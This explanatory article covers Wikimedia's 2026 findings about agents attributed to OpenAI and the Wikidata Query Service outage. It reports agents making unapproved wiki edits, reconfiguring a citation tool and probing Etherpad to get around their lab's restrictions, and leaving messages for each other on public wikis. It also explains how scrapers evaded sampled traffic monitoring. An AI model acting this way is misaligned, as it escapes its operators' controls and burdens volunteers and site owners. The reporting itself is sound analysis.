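# OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's platforms: the May 2026 outage and the October 2026 findings

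## What Wikimedia reported in October 2026

The Wikimedia Foundation is a non-profit organisation in California that hosts Wikipedia and related projects. On 5 October 2026 it reported that AI agents had edited its wikis without approval, tried to misuse two of its tools and sent its servers millions of requests. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as web requests, to complete a task. The Foundation believes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, operated these agents. It also said that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May.

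Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, reported the findings in a statement titled *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents, reproduces much of its wording in the article *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The press and Wikimedia call an agent "rogue" when it acts outside the limits its operator intended. In *Wikimedia und OpenAI-Agenten*, the AI consultant Januschewsky (2026) gives bypassing restrictions as the typical case. An agent that edits a page because the edit helps with its task is rogue in this sense, whether or not anything in the program resembles a wish to do harm.

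The outage ran from 7 to 11 May 2026, five months before Wikimedia's October statement. It affected the Wikidata Query Service, which answers structured questions about Wikimedia's database of facts, and not Wikipedia as a whole. As a side effect, the database's own website, wikidata.org, also had to turn away some requests. Deckelmann said only that OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage. The headline of Holt's article, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026), omits both the month and the "may". A Reuters story, which ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), went further, saying that the agents' page visits and queries seem to have "triggered" the disruption. That is a stronger claim, because a contribution can be small and one of several. The engineers who dealt with the outage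 at the time blamed "aggressive scrapers", programs that collect web pages or data in bulk, but named no operator in their working ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026).

### The edits and the attempts on Wikimedia's tools

The Foundation runs the servers and employs the security staff, but volunteers write the content. Wikipedia alone has more than 67 million articles in some 300 languages, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, a report for the news site The Record. Volunteers also decide which programs may edit. Bots were editing Wikipedia long before language models existed, and the community allows them if their operators disclose them and get approval first. Nobody sought approval for the edits that Wikimedia now attributes to OpenAI's agents.

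The Foundation published a list of these edits. Almost all of them were tests in wiki sandboxes, pages set aside for trying things out, which general readers do not normally see. Greig describes the edits as "not published", which is slightly imprecise, because a wiki saves sandbox edits in the same way as any others. Deckelmann's point was about who would come across them. A few other edits changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation believes they were meant to turn the tool into a proxy, a server that fetches a page on behalf of another computer, so that the request seems to come from the server. It called these edits "potentially malicious".

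The other tool was Etherpad, open-source software that lets several people edit the same text at once. Wikimedia hosts a public copy for its community. Agents tried to compromise it and to use it as a proxy for fetching data from other websites. Both attempts failed. Other agents simply used it to take notes about their tasks. Bot Mutiny quotes a description of these agents as "also likely operated by OpenAI".

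### The automated traffic

The traffic was far larger in volume than the rest of the reported activity. The Foundation counted "millions of automated requests" to its public APIs, millions of pages collected and "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the Wikidata Query Service. An API is an interface through which programs request data from a website. Wikimedia keeps its public APIs open to everyone, and the Foundation also sells a separate service, the Wikimedia Enterprise API, to large commercial users. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) explains that this service packages the same publicly available data in a form that companies can reuse more easily.

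Most of the pages came from two projects, Wikimedia Commons and Wikidata. Wikimedia Commons is the shared library of photographs, drawings, recordings and other media used to illustrate Wikipedia's articles. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) describes Wikidata as a database of facts, covering dates, places, people and the links between them, that volunteers maintain and programs can read. Where an encyclopedia article would mention a chemist's date of birth in a sentence, Wikidata stores it as a separate entry attached to the item for her, in the same form as every other date of birth in the database.

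The query service uses that uniformity to search the database for entries that meet several conditions at once, such as every chemist born in Vienna before 1900 who also held a patent. Compiling that list by hand would mean opening thousands of pages. Researchers, librarians and software developers use the service for such questions. A web server can often answer a request for a popular page with a stored copy, but a new question needs a new search, and a very broad or badly framed one can occupy the machine for a long time. The hundreds of thousands of queries are therefore not necessarily a lighter load than the millions of page requests, and they are the part of the traffic most directly relevant to the May outage.

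None of this traffic required the agents to break into anything. The APIs and the query service exist for programs to use, and Wikimedia welcomes a researcher who sends a few hundred queries in an afternoon. The complaint here is about the number of requests and about not knowing who is sending them. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, in *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), took the traffic to be the Foundation's greatest worry. Deckelmann's own list of worries was wider and included what could have happened, the difficulty of investigating, and the growing risk from agents in general.

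### Agents and scrapers

In October the Foundation used the word "agents", whereas Wikimedia's engineers had written about "scrapers" in May. The terms have different meanings but can apply to the same traffic.

An ordinary scraper follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. It takes the next address on a list, fetches the page, saves it and repeats. If the website rejects a request, the scraper waits, tries again or stops, as programmed. In an agent, the language model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. An agent looking for a statistic may try a search page, then an API. If the site that holds the statistic blocks it, the agent may look for another server to fetch the page on its behalf, even if nobody anticipated that route. An agent can also write and run a scraper, and then the distinction doesn't help anyone watching from outside.

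Some of these findings are stronger evidence of an AI agent than others. A scraper would be unlikely to change a citation tool's settings to reach a third website unless it had been written to do exactly that, but an agent might do so while improvising a way around an obstacle. A long run of requests for Wikidata pages could come from either. Wikimedia's staff wrote in slides on bot traffic that one robot user is hard to tell from another and that "anyone can pretend to be 'AIbot'". The "aggressive scrapers" in the engineers' May ticket could therefore have been OpenAI's agents or somebody else's programs, and the word "scrapers" is weak evidence either way.

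### What the Foundation did not find

Deckelmann reported that the Foundation had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its systems to coordinate with one another.

The question of coordination arose because researchers had shown in September that agents were leaving messages for each other on other public wikis. The closest thing to this that Wikimedia found was the agents' notes in Etherpad, which other agents could read and act on. The Foundation judged that the note-taking "did not appear to turn into coordination". This cautious wording is probably right, because it is hard to establish who read the notes.

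Both results depend on how well Wikimedia could investigate. Its statement mentions the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". The Foundation also set out to learn whether its websites had been affected by AI agents, "focusing on those operated by OpenAI", so the findings do not show how OpenAI's agents compare with those of other companies. Another company's agents might have done the same things on the same pages and attracted less attention.

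In its statement, the Foundation said it was "deeply concerned" about the effect of rogue agents on platforms like its own. Part of the concern was about harms that had not happened. Agents might exploit security vulnerabilities or make misleading edits in large numbers, and volunteers and security staff would then have to detect and undo the damage. Deckelmann wrote that OpenAI must accept responsibility for monitoring its agents and preventing such risks. She also asked all AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify and to let those owners choose how the systems interact with their services.

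### The order of events

The Foundation investigated because of others' earlier reports. The May outage comes first in the sequence below, but Wikimedia did not publicly connect it with OpenAI until October, five months later.

- 7–11 May 2026: The Wikidata Query Service suffers a partial outage. Wikimedia's engineers blame scrapers and limit their requests.
- 11 May: Agents make their first attempt to edit a group of German-language wikis, according to tbreak. They first succeed on 24 May.
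- May and June: Agents use one of these wikis, DseWiki, as a message board, and their activity rises sharply in June. Fortune (2026) puts the whole episode at roughly two months.
- July: News follows of a breach in which OpenAI models reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the episode to that month.
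- 4 September: Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen publish *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the report on the German wiki, which Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarised the same day.
- 9 September: Reuters, in a story that Euronext carried, reports that investigators have found at least ten more sites with similar messages.
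- 10 September: Volunteers are still turning up new ones, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).
- September: OpenAI acknowledges that its agents used wikis as improvised message boards, as reported in CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.
- Week before 5 October: Researchers say that OpenAI agents scraped data from the websites of more than 50 organisations over six months, Greig reports.
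- 5 October: The Wikimedia Foundation publishes Deckelmann's statement. OpenAI does not respond to The Record's request for comment.
- By 6 October: OpenAI replies through Reuters.

DseWiki was an obscure programming wiki, and TechSpot corrected the mistaken belief that it was the German Wikipedia. TechSpot reported that the agents were active there for around six weeks, while Fortune reported two months, perhaps because one counted from the first successful edit and the other from the first attempt.

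The first attempt on the German wikis was on 11 May, the day Wikimedia's engineers restored the query service to normal. The timing is some reason to think OpenAI's agents were active on the open web by about the time of the outage, but it is not evidence of whether they queried Wikidata that week or what they queried it for.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings", was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity and would share relevant information as the work continued. In the remarks Business Standard published, he neither accepted nor disputed that the agents were OpenAI's.

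## How the Wikidata Query Service failed in May 2026

The outage began on Thursday 7 May 2026, when scrapers overloaded the Wikidata Query Service's servers in Virginia. Many queries went unanswered. The service also stopped taking in new data, which slowed requests to wikidata.org, a separate system. Each of these failures resulted from the way Wikimedia had built the service.

### How the service answers a query

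Wikimedia keeps Wikidata's facts in two systems. Volunteers edit the first, the website wikidata.org, which runs on much the same software as Wikipedia and stores each item as a block of text. This format works well for looking at one item but poorly for finding every item that meets some condition, because the software would have to open the items one after another. Malyshev et al. (2018) describe the format as hardly suitable for advanced analysis.

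The query service (WDQS) holds a second copy of the facts in a form that suits searching. Each fact is stored as a "triple" of an item, a property and a value, such as France, capital, Paris. The value of one triple can be the item in another, such as a triple giving the mayor of Paris, so the triples form a network, or graph. Blazegraph is the database software that stores and searches this graph.

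Users write queries in a language called SPARQL. A SPARQL query is roughly a set of triples with blanks, and Blazegraph looks for everything that could fill the blanks.

The copy also has to keep up with the original, which volunteers and their bots edit all day. A program called the streaming updater does this. Its central part reads the stream of edits and works out which triples each edit adds or removes. Another part, the consumer, runs on every query server and writes those changes into that server's copy. Wikimedia's engineers planned this design in 2021 to replace an updater that repeated all the work on every server. In *WDQS Streaming Updater*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, they expected it to raise throughput by a factor of five to ten.

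The update lag is how far a server's copy is behind Wikidata. It is normally short, but it stays short only if Blazegraph accepts the consumer's changes, and Blazegraph handles the consumer like any other client.

### Why the number of queries is a poor measure of load

SLV Lab (2025), part of the State Library Victoria in Australia, gives a very cheap query as a teaching example:

`SELECT ?capital WHERE { wd:Q142 wdt:P36 ?capital . }`

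Q142 is Wikidata's number for France, P36 is the property "capital", and `?capital` is the blank. Blazegraph keeps its triples in sorted order, so it can go straight to the place where France and "capital" occur together, read off Paris and stop. The size of the database, whether a million triples or ten billion, makes no difference to this query.

A costlier query comes from a bug report, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Multiple deleted items still available in Wikidata Query Service*. The user ran a bot that keeps Wikidata's entries on software projects up to date, and wanted to find the project whose code was at a particular web address. The query asks for every item that has a code repository, turns each repository's address into plain text, and then checks whether the text contains the address in question:

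`?project wdt:P1324 ?repo . FILTER(CONTAINS(STR(?repo), "..."))`

Sorted order is no help here, because the words could occur anywhere in an address. Blazegraph has to go through all of the addresses. If 100,000 items had one, it would make 100,000 checks. The answer was a single line, just as it was for France, so the size of an answer is no guide to the work behind it. (The single line was also wrong. It named an item whose page had been deleted from Wikidata in October 2025, a deletion that had never reached the query service's copy.)

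Queries with several conditions can be much worse than this. To find chemists who were born in Vienna and held a patent, Blazegraph might start with the people born in Vienna and check each one, or it might start with every patent holder in the database, which could take far longer. Someone who accidentally leaves out a condition can ask for millions of combinations.

The service therefore stops any query after 60 seconds. If a quick query takes a hundredth of a second, a thousand of them would keep one processor busy for 10 seconds. A thousand queries that run for the full minute would keep it busy for nearly 17 hours and return only error messages.

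### The overload and the rejected updates

Novaknown, citing Wikimedia's incident report, says the outage lasted from 15:10 UTC on 7 May to 13:50 UTC on 11 May, a total of 94 hours and 40 minutes. At the peak, half of all requests from outside Wikimedia timed out.

Some of those requests may have been simple. A server can work on only a limited number of queries at once. When demanding queries fill that capacity, even a query for the capital of France has to wait, and it can time out before Blazegraph has done much work on it. Programs that automatically retry failed queries then add to the queue.

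The engineers described a second problem in their working ticket on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. The query service has a throttle to protect Blazegraph from clients that send too many requests, and in May it also refused requests from Wikimedia's own updater. The throttle works as a "token bucket", which gives each client an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Each request uses up some of the allowance, and a client with none left gets error 429, "too many requests".

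The engineers did not explain why the updater exceeded its allowance, but scrapers' queries probably slowed it down. The service's published limits allow a client 60 seconds of processing time in every 60 seconds. The updater would stay well within such a limit on a quiet server, but each batch of changes takes longer when the server is full of scrapers' queries. The updater could then use up its allowance without sending more than usual.

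Once the throttle was rejecting updates, the servers' copies of the data began to fall out of date. By 17:00 UTC on Thursday, less than two hours into the outage, update lag across the Virginia data centre had passed Wikimedia's own limit. The lag kept rising, and Novaknown reports that six servers eventually held data more than 20 hours old. Queries that succeeded might therefore have returned facts from the day before.

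The service's other main data centre, in Dallas, was unaffected, which is one reason to call the outage partial. The engineers did not explain the difference, but the simplest explanation is that the scrapers' requests were going to Virginia.

The throttle had caused the same trouble nine years earlier. On 8 August 2017 it rejected the updater's requests on one server, and the updater stopped working. The engineer who opened a ticket about this, Wikimedia Phabricator (2017), thought it would probably be better to make the updater cope with rejection than to treat it as a special case. A colleague disagreed and wrote that updates "should definitely be excluded" from the throttle. The team moved the task to "Done" that evening. The team may have exempted the updater and lost the exemption when Wikimedia later replaced it, or may only have made the old updater recover after a rejection. Either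 way, the throttle still applied to the updater in 2026 as it did to ordinary clients.

### How the lag slowed down Wikidata itself

The last step in the chain was a deliberate safeguard. Bots make most of the edits to Wikidata, and they once edited so fast that the query service fell behind, sometimes by days. Wikimedia tried a fixed limit on bots' edits but had to withdraw it. According to an older ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the limit broke a mass-messaging tool and slowed bots even when the servers had spare capacity.

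Wikimedia turned instead to a voluntary system called maxlag. A bot includes a number in each request, commonly 5, that sets the maximum delay. If the current delay is higher, Wikidata refuses the request and the bot waits before trying again. The delay was originally measured in seconds and covered only Wikidata's own databases. To include the query service, Wikimedia divided the query servers' median lag in seconds by 60, so a bot set to 5 pauses when that lag passes five minutes.

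The formula may have changed since. By November 2025, engineers were saying that bots had to slow down when the lag reached ten minutes, which would mean dividing the lag in seconds by 120. The change would have made little difference in May 2026. A median lag of 20 hours is 72,000 seconds, which gives 1,200 under the old formula and 600 under the newer one, both more than a hundred times what a typical bot accepts.

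This safeguard was designed for times when the query service falls behind because people are editing too fast. In May it fell behind because of too many heavy queries. Slowing down the edits kept the backlog from growing as quickly, but did nothing about those queries. It also slowed down volunteers whose bots follow the rules, while the scrapers could carry on as before.

Wikimedia's developers already knew about part of this weakness. After the streaming updater came into use, one of them proposed in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Remove Wikidata query service lag from Wikidata maxlag* that the query service's lag no longer count towards maxlag. One argument in favour was that "only well-behaved bots are actually throttled". The others declined the proposal, preferring to keep the link in case edits ever outran the new updater too.

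Bot owners had run into the safeguard weeks before the outage. On 3 April 2026, a developer of Pywikibot, a widely used toolkit for writing wiki bots, reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* that the delay value had been extremely high for several days. It had not dropped below 6, so bots with the default setting of 5 always failed. The developer traced the start of the problem to 25 March and most of the reports to a single query server.

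### Four days of repair

The engineers identified the lag on Friday morning, when they reviewed the alerts. At 09:44 UTC, about eighteen and a half hours after the outage began, they took the main query servers in Virginia out of rotation, so no public queries reached them. The updater could then write its changes again. The engineers put the servers back at 10:51, and the lag soon started to rise again. The updater itself was probably not at fault, since it worked without the public queries and failed when they returned.

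They also rate-limited the clients sending the most aggressive queries. The limits applied worldwide at the "edge", the outer layer of servers that receives requests before passing them on. The ticket is slightly inconsistent about the order of events. According to its opening description, rate limits reduced the timeouts while the lag kept growing, but according to its closing summary, the limits came after the servers' first period out of rotation. Perhaps the engineers set limits more than once. Some of the limits also affected legitimate users, according to Novaknown, and Wikimedia later lifted them.

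By the end of Friday the engineers understood both problems, the scrapers and the throttle. One of them had written a simple patch that would let the updater's requests through, but he hadn't thought through the side effects and chose not to deploy it just before a weekend. His caution was reasonable, because on a server with no spare processing time, an updater without limits would take time away from users' queries, and more of them might fail. The team decided to set limits by hand and restart Blazegraph where necessary.

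Friday's limits did not end the outage, which continued through Saturday and Sunday. On Monday 11 May, the engineers examined the query service's complete logs and found a scraper that the limits had missed. They wrote a rule to restrict requests matching its characteristics, and timeouts fell to their usual rate. Servers with old data stayed out of rotation until they had caught up. When the engineers next updated the ticket, fewer than 5% of queries were failing and the alerts had cleared.

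The timing is good evidence that this scraper accounted for most of the remaining overload, at least by Monday. Its contribution on Thursday, when the engineers saw a group of scrapers, is less clear. The timing does not show whether OpenAI's agents were responsible for any of this traffic.

### How the engineers missed a scraper

Wikimedia's engineers based Friday's limits on a sample of traffic. Wikimedia receives so many requests that Turnilo, the tool they used to analyse the traffic, works from one request in every 128, taken from all of Wikimedia's projects together. The engineers wrote that this sample had not "captured" the scraper they found on Monday. If they meant that the sample contained none of its requests, the scraper must have sent very few, or the sample must have missed them by a very unlikely chance.

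Each request has a 127 in 128 chance of being left out. If the sampling is random, the chance of missing all *N* requests from one client is (127/128)^*N*, which falls quickly as *N* grows:

| Requests from one client | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 1 | 37% |
| 640 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,280 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 12,800 | 100 | practically zero |

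A scraper that helped keep a group of servers overloaded for days almost certainly sent more than 1,280 requests, so it is more likely that its requests were in the sample and nobody noticed them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but the engineers' wording suggests that the requests were absent.

A damaging scraper could go unnoticed in at least two ways. One is to send few queries that each take a long time to run. A program that sends one query at a time, each running for the full 60 seconds, makes 1,440 requests a day. About 11 of them would end up in the sample, mixed in with traffic to Wikipedia and every other project. Forty copies of the program would use forty times as much processing time but account for only about 450 sampled requests a day, so a ranking of clients by number of requests would still place busier ones above them.

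A scraper can also spread its requests over many internet addresses. If it sent ten queries from each of 1,000 addresses, the sample would contain about 78 of the 10,000 queries, from about 75 addresses. Nearly all of those addresses would appear just once and look like ordinary visitors. To see the pattern, an engineer would need to notice something else the requests had in common, such as the wording of the queries. The rule that ended the outage matched the scraper's "signatures", but the engineers did not publish what these were.

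The query service's own logs avoid most of this difficulty. They exclude traffic to other projects and record the text of each query, whether it succeeded, and the User-Agent string, a label that a program attaches to its web requests to identify itself. An engineer can use these logs to look for clients whose queries keep failing, even if those clients send relatively few queries.

During an earlier overload, on 10 November 2025, Wikimedia staff's usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic, so two engineers searched Blazegraph's log by hand. They found a client with a very generic label that seemed to send only malformed queries, and blocked it. The overload had already passed, so they couldn't tell whether the block had helped. One of them wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) that the team should be better prepared next time if it repaired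 a monitoring dashboard and blocked some abusive queries in advance.

Three years earlier, the service had suffered three incidents in about three weeks. The worst ended when engineers found and banned one abusive client. They opened a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator to work out how they had found it and to create a tool or instructions for finding such clients in future. In May 2026, it still took them until the fourth day of the outage to find the source.

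### An ageing database

The query service was so unreliable well before May that Wikimedia had set up a new team, the Wikidata Platform team, to deal with the problems. In Wikidata's May 2026 proposal *New Database Backend for WDQS*, that team counted roughly one incident a week that affected the service's reliability targets. In January, scrapers had taken the service down completely, as Novaknown also reports. The May outage was unusual mainly because it lasted so long.

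The team blamed much of the instability on Blazegraph, open-source software that, according to the proposal, nobody has maintained since Amazon acquired the project in 2018. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, puts the last major update earlier, in 2015. It says that soon after Wikidata committed itself to Blazegraph, Amazon hired the software's developers, who then worked on a proprietary product. Bluerasberry, who wrote the article, is a Wikipedia editor who develops Wikidata content and tools at the University of Virginia, and declares an interest in the subject.

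Readers of the article disagreed about how much of this was bad luck. Bawolff wrote that the Foundation could have hired people to develop Blazegraph itself, since only about two people seemed to have written most of it. Legoktm, who was on a Wikimedia software team at the time, replied that Blazegraph was the third choice. Wikimedia had first considered a system of its own, and then a database called Titan, whose developers were also hired away at about the time of the decision. When the same thing happened to Blazegraph, Wikimedia kept it rather than start again. Bawolff's criticism is still fair, because an open licence allows an organisation to maintain abandoned software but somebody has to pay for the work.

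Meanwhile Wikidata kept growing. More data slows broad searches, as well as recovery when a copy of the database becomes corrupt. *Wikidata Query Service graph database reload at home, 2025 edition* (2025), a Wikimedia post, describes how to do a full import in about a week on a good desktop computer. According to Novaknown, the post also says that the database had become increasingly unstable as it grew, and that repairing one earlier corruption had taken about 60 days.

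As a temporary solution, Wikimedia made the database smaller. On 20 January 2026 it finished moving the data about scholarly articles, about a third of Wikidata's items, into a separate graph with its own query address. Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split* says the split was meant to keep the service stable and able to grow in the medium term. Bluerasberry describes it as a way to "delay the crash by 2 years", provided that Wikidata also keeps its restrictions on large data imports. Researchers who want both kinds of data now have to write a query in two parts, which Bluerasberry considers too difficult in practice. The outage came less than four months after the split, which left more room for growth but could not protect the servers from an unlimited number of demanding queries.

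The long-term fix is to replace Blazegraph. In its May proposal, the Wikidata Platform team recommended QLever, a database developed at the University of Freiburg in Germany. The team had tested QLever between October and March and found that it could load all of Wikidata and met or exceeded its performance targets when compared with Blazegraph. Bluerasberry, whose project already uses QLever, says that it and Virtuoso, another candidate, have 10 to 100 times Blazegraph's capacity.

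Bawolff doubted that figure because the benchmarks he had seen did not seem to test the databases with many people querying at once, or with edits arriving all the time. The query service failed under those conditions in May. The Wikidata Platform team's tests partly addressed his objection by including repeated updates and a replay of real queries, but the team acknowledged that its set of queries was limited. Bawolff also pointed out that QLever had only about five active developers, mostly in a university, and could one day be abandoned like Blazegraph. The team plans to separate the database from the rest of the service, which would make the next replacement easier.

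A faster database would probably have made the May outage shorter or milder, since the same queries would have used less processing time. It would not have helped the engineers find the missing scraper. If Wikimedia had carried the old rules over to the new system, a throttle could still have rejected the updater.

### The follow-up fixes

After the outage, the engineers listed three pieces of work. They would add instructions to their emergency handbook for tracing traffic directly from the logs as it arrives. They would exempt the updater from the throttle with an existing workaround, which they planned to deploy and test in the current sprint (a period, usually a few weeks, for which a team plans its work). They had also begun looking at ways to improve the service's real-time traffic analysis.

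The exemption is the most specific of the three. It would have kept the copies more up to date and spared the volunteers' bots, although users' queries would still have timed out. The team has marked the ticket as resolved, but that status covers only the incident. The exemption is still listed there as work to be done, and there is no later comment confirming it, so it is unclear whether Wikimedia ever put it into use.

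In the longer term, the engineers want to move throttling from the query servers to a gateway, a separate system that checks outside requests before they reach the database. The updater runs inside Wikimedia's network, so it would not need to pass through the gateway. The move away from Blazegraph is due by summer 2027, according to the schedule Bluerasberry describes.

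## The unapproved edits and the attempts to use Wikimedia's tools as proxies

Unlike a query to the Wikidata Query Service, which only reads data, an edit changes a page, and the volunteers who run Wikimedia's wikis require programs to have permission to edit. Some agents edited without permission and also tried to get Wikimedia's tools to fetch pages from other websites for them.

### The list of edits

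The Foundation published its list of edits on its security website, in a data file dated 4 October 2026, the day before Deckelmann's statement. Wiki software stores every saved version of a page, with the time and the account responsible, so it is possible to compile such a list long after the event.

In her statement, Deckelmann gave proportions instead of numbers, such as "almost all" for the sandbox tests, which indicates what kind of edits the agents made but not how many. Greig linked to the list, but neither he nor Bot Mutiny gave a total, named the wikis, or said when the agents made the edits or what kind of accounts they used.

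The edits may have been on wikis other than Wikipedia. Greig says they were to Wikipedia pages, but Bot Mutiny's account of the statement refers to Wikimedia's wikis in general. There are hundreds of these, including Wikidata, Wikimedia Commons and sites where volunteers and developers organise their work.

English Wikipedia has a shared sandbox, which a bot regularly clears, and registered editors can have their own for drafting articles. A typical test edit is a word or link that somebody types to see it appear. Such edits do very little harm because they mislead no readers and volunteers rarely need to correct them.

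The simplest explanation for the agents' tests is that they were saving lines in a sandbox to check whether they could write to the site at all. Outside Wikimedia, agents posted "test link" edits on the UseModWiki sandbox page on 11 May, according to Willison. Agents started posting on DseWiki later that month, and in mid-June they made about 13,000 edits there in one week. The Foundation reported no such escalation on its own wikis, but the sequence elsewhere is a reason to treat even trivial test edits as a possible early warning.

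### The citation tool

A citation tool saves editors from copying a source's title, author, publisher and date into separate fields by hand. The editor pastes in the address of a newspaper article, for example, and the tool's server fetches the page, extracts those details and returns a finished footnote. Citoid, which comes with Wikipedia's visual editor, works this way. Press accounts of the statement do not name the tool whose configuration the agents changed, so it could be Citoid or another tool that volunteers use.

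Such a tool can serve as a proxy because the editor's computer never contacts the newspaper's server. This makes no difference to most editors, but it could help an agent that cannot reach the newspaper's website directly.

A citation tool needs configuration because websites arrange their pages differently, and it must have rules for finding the author or date on each one. Wikimedia's developers often keep such settings on wiki pages, where volunteers can improve them. The agents changed the configuration by editing a wiki, so at least some of this tool's settings must have been on a page they could edit. Deckelmann did not describe the changes, but they may have concerned what the tool returns. A citation tool normally returns only a few details about a page, which would be of little use to an agent looking for a table of figures.

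### Why an agent might look for a proxy

An AI lab can run its agents in a restricted environment, a computer system whose outside connections the lab controls. The lab might allow visits only to approved websites, or let agents read pages but not send anything. Business Today (2026) reported that the agents on DseWiki had read-only internet access and got around this limit through a flaw in the wiki.

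Suppose a lab's list of approved sites includes Wikimedia's, and an agent needs a figure from a government statistics site that is not on the list. The agent cannot open that site itself, but a Wikimedia tool can, and if the tool passes the page on, the lab's list no longer limits what the agent can read.

Restrictions set by the destination website can create the same incentive. A publisher may refuse requests from AI companies but accept them from Wikimedia, whose editors cite its articles. Wikimedia's staff would find it hard to tell the two situations apart, because in both they would see only an agent trying to reach another website through their tool.

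### Why Wikimedia called the edits "potentially malicious"

Using a tool as a proxy can cause trouble for its owner even if nobody accesses the owner's data. The websites it contacts receive every request from the tool's address. If they receive too many, their operators may complain to Wikimedia or block the tool, and volunteers can then no longer use it to cite those websites.

A tool that fetches any address it receives may also expose an organisation's internal systems, because the server it runs on can often reach systems that outsiders cannot. Security engineers call an attack that exploits this server-side request forgery. Developers commonly guard against it by restricting the addresses that a tool may fetch. By Deckelmann's account, the agents were after data from "remote services", meaning services run by others. She did not say that they were after Wikimedia's internal systems.

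The word "potentially" reflects doubt about the purpose of the edits. A page's history records what changed and when, but readers have to infer the reason from the change itself. The Foundation wrote that it "believes" the edits were meant to misuse the tool. A volunteer trying to make a citation tool work better with a particular newspaper might also change its settings incorrectly. But the Foundation's reading is more convincing given that agents tried to reach other websites through Etherpad, which has nothing to do with citations.

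It is less clear whether the edits worked. Deckelmann described the attempts on Etherpad as unsuccessful, but in the passages about the citation tool that Bot Mutiny quotes, she mentions only the intention. Her finding of no evidence of a compromise does not settle the question, because fetching pages from other websites is roughly what a citation tool is built to do, and an agent could benefit from that without gaining access to anything of Wikimedia's.

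### The attempts on Etherpad

Etherpad is a simpler tool that lets a user open a blank page, called a pad, and share its address with colleagues. Wikimedia's volunteers and staff use it for things like minutes and rough drafts. It doesn't require an account, so an agent can open a pad as easily as a person can.

Some agents tried to compromise Etherpad, that is, to gain control of it or access to its data beyond what its owner allows. The press has quoted no technical details of these attempts or of the attempts to use Etherpad as a proxy, but the two may have been connected. Etherpad is a text editor with little reason to retrieve web pages, so an agent would probably have had to find a flaw in it before using it as a proxy. The citation tool already fetched pages, which could explain why agents tried to reconfigure it instead of breaking into it.

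These attempts are more serious than the sandbox edits. In many countries, a person who tries to break into a server can be prosecuted even if the attempt fails. Januschewsky argues against calling the episode a horror, as some commenters on LinkedIn did, because the attempts on Etherpad failed and readers never saw the sandbox edits. That describes the outcome fairly, but it is less reassuring about the agents, since nobody has reported that they gave up on their own or that OpenAI stopped them. The attempts may have failed only because Etherpad had no flaw that the agents could find.

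Other agents used Etherpad for its ordinary purpose, writing notes about their tasks. A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and an agent's working files may disappear when its run ends. Notes on an outside website remain available in both cases. A pad that lists the pages an agent has already checked could save it from checking them again. The pad could also help another agent with a similar task, as messages did on the German wiki, but the Foundation found no sign of this on Etherpad.

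### Where the headlines went too far

Some news reports made the edits sound more secret or more damaging than the Foundation had. TechSpot's headline, *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*, wrongly describes the wikis as private. Wikimedia does have some private wikis for staff and committees, but the agents would have needed a login, or a way past it, to open one, and Deckelmann reported no evidence of any compromise. The error probably comes from her remark that the edits were not on pages "with visibility to general readers". Most wiki sandboxes are public, but readers have little reason to visit them.

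TechSpot also wrote that the agents apparently used these pages to fetch data from remote servers or to try to coordinate with one another. The attempt to fetch data involved the citation tool, and the Foundation looked for coordination but found no evidence of it. TechSpot opened its article by saying that the Foundation had accused OpenAI of using its servers to "test" its agents' malicious capabilities. Deckelmann did not accuse OpenAI of running an experiment on Wikimedia; her phrase "testing edits" referred to the kind of edit that people make in a sandbox.

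WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) reported changes to "Wiki-Einträgen", or wiki entries, which most readers would take to mean encyclopedia articles. Schurter's *KI-Agenten von OpenAI attackierten Wikipedia* (2026) says the agents attacked Wikipedia. "Attack" is a reasonable word for the attempts to compromise Etherpad, but Etherpad is a separate service, and breaking into it would not by itself have given anyone control of Wikipedia. The article's summary adds that OpenAI "liess" its agents attack the platform, a German verb that can mean either that the company let them do it or that it had them do it. Deckelmann accused OpenAI of failing to monitor its agents, which fits only the first meaning.

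Greig's headline errs slightly in the other direction by saying that the agents "tried to edit pages". They did edit pages, though hardly any that readers would notice. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) is closer to the statement, describing unauthorised actions that included edits to wikis.

### How a bot gets approval

Each wiki's community makes its own rules about bots. English Wikipedia's rules are among the most detailed, and under them the person who runs a bot is responsible for it.

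The operator first creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "bot" in its name, and states on its user page who runs it. The operator then files a public request explaining what the bot will do, which pages it will edit, how fast, and how closely a person will supervise it. Any editor can comment. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of a few experienced volunteers, may ask for changes or reject the request. If the plan looks sound, a member authorises a trial, often of a few dozen edits, and editors check the results for mistakes.

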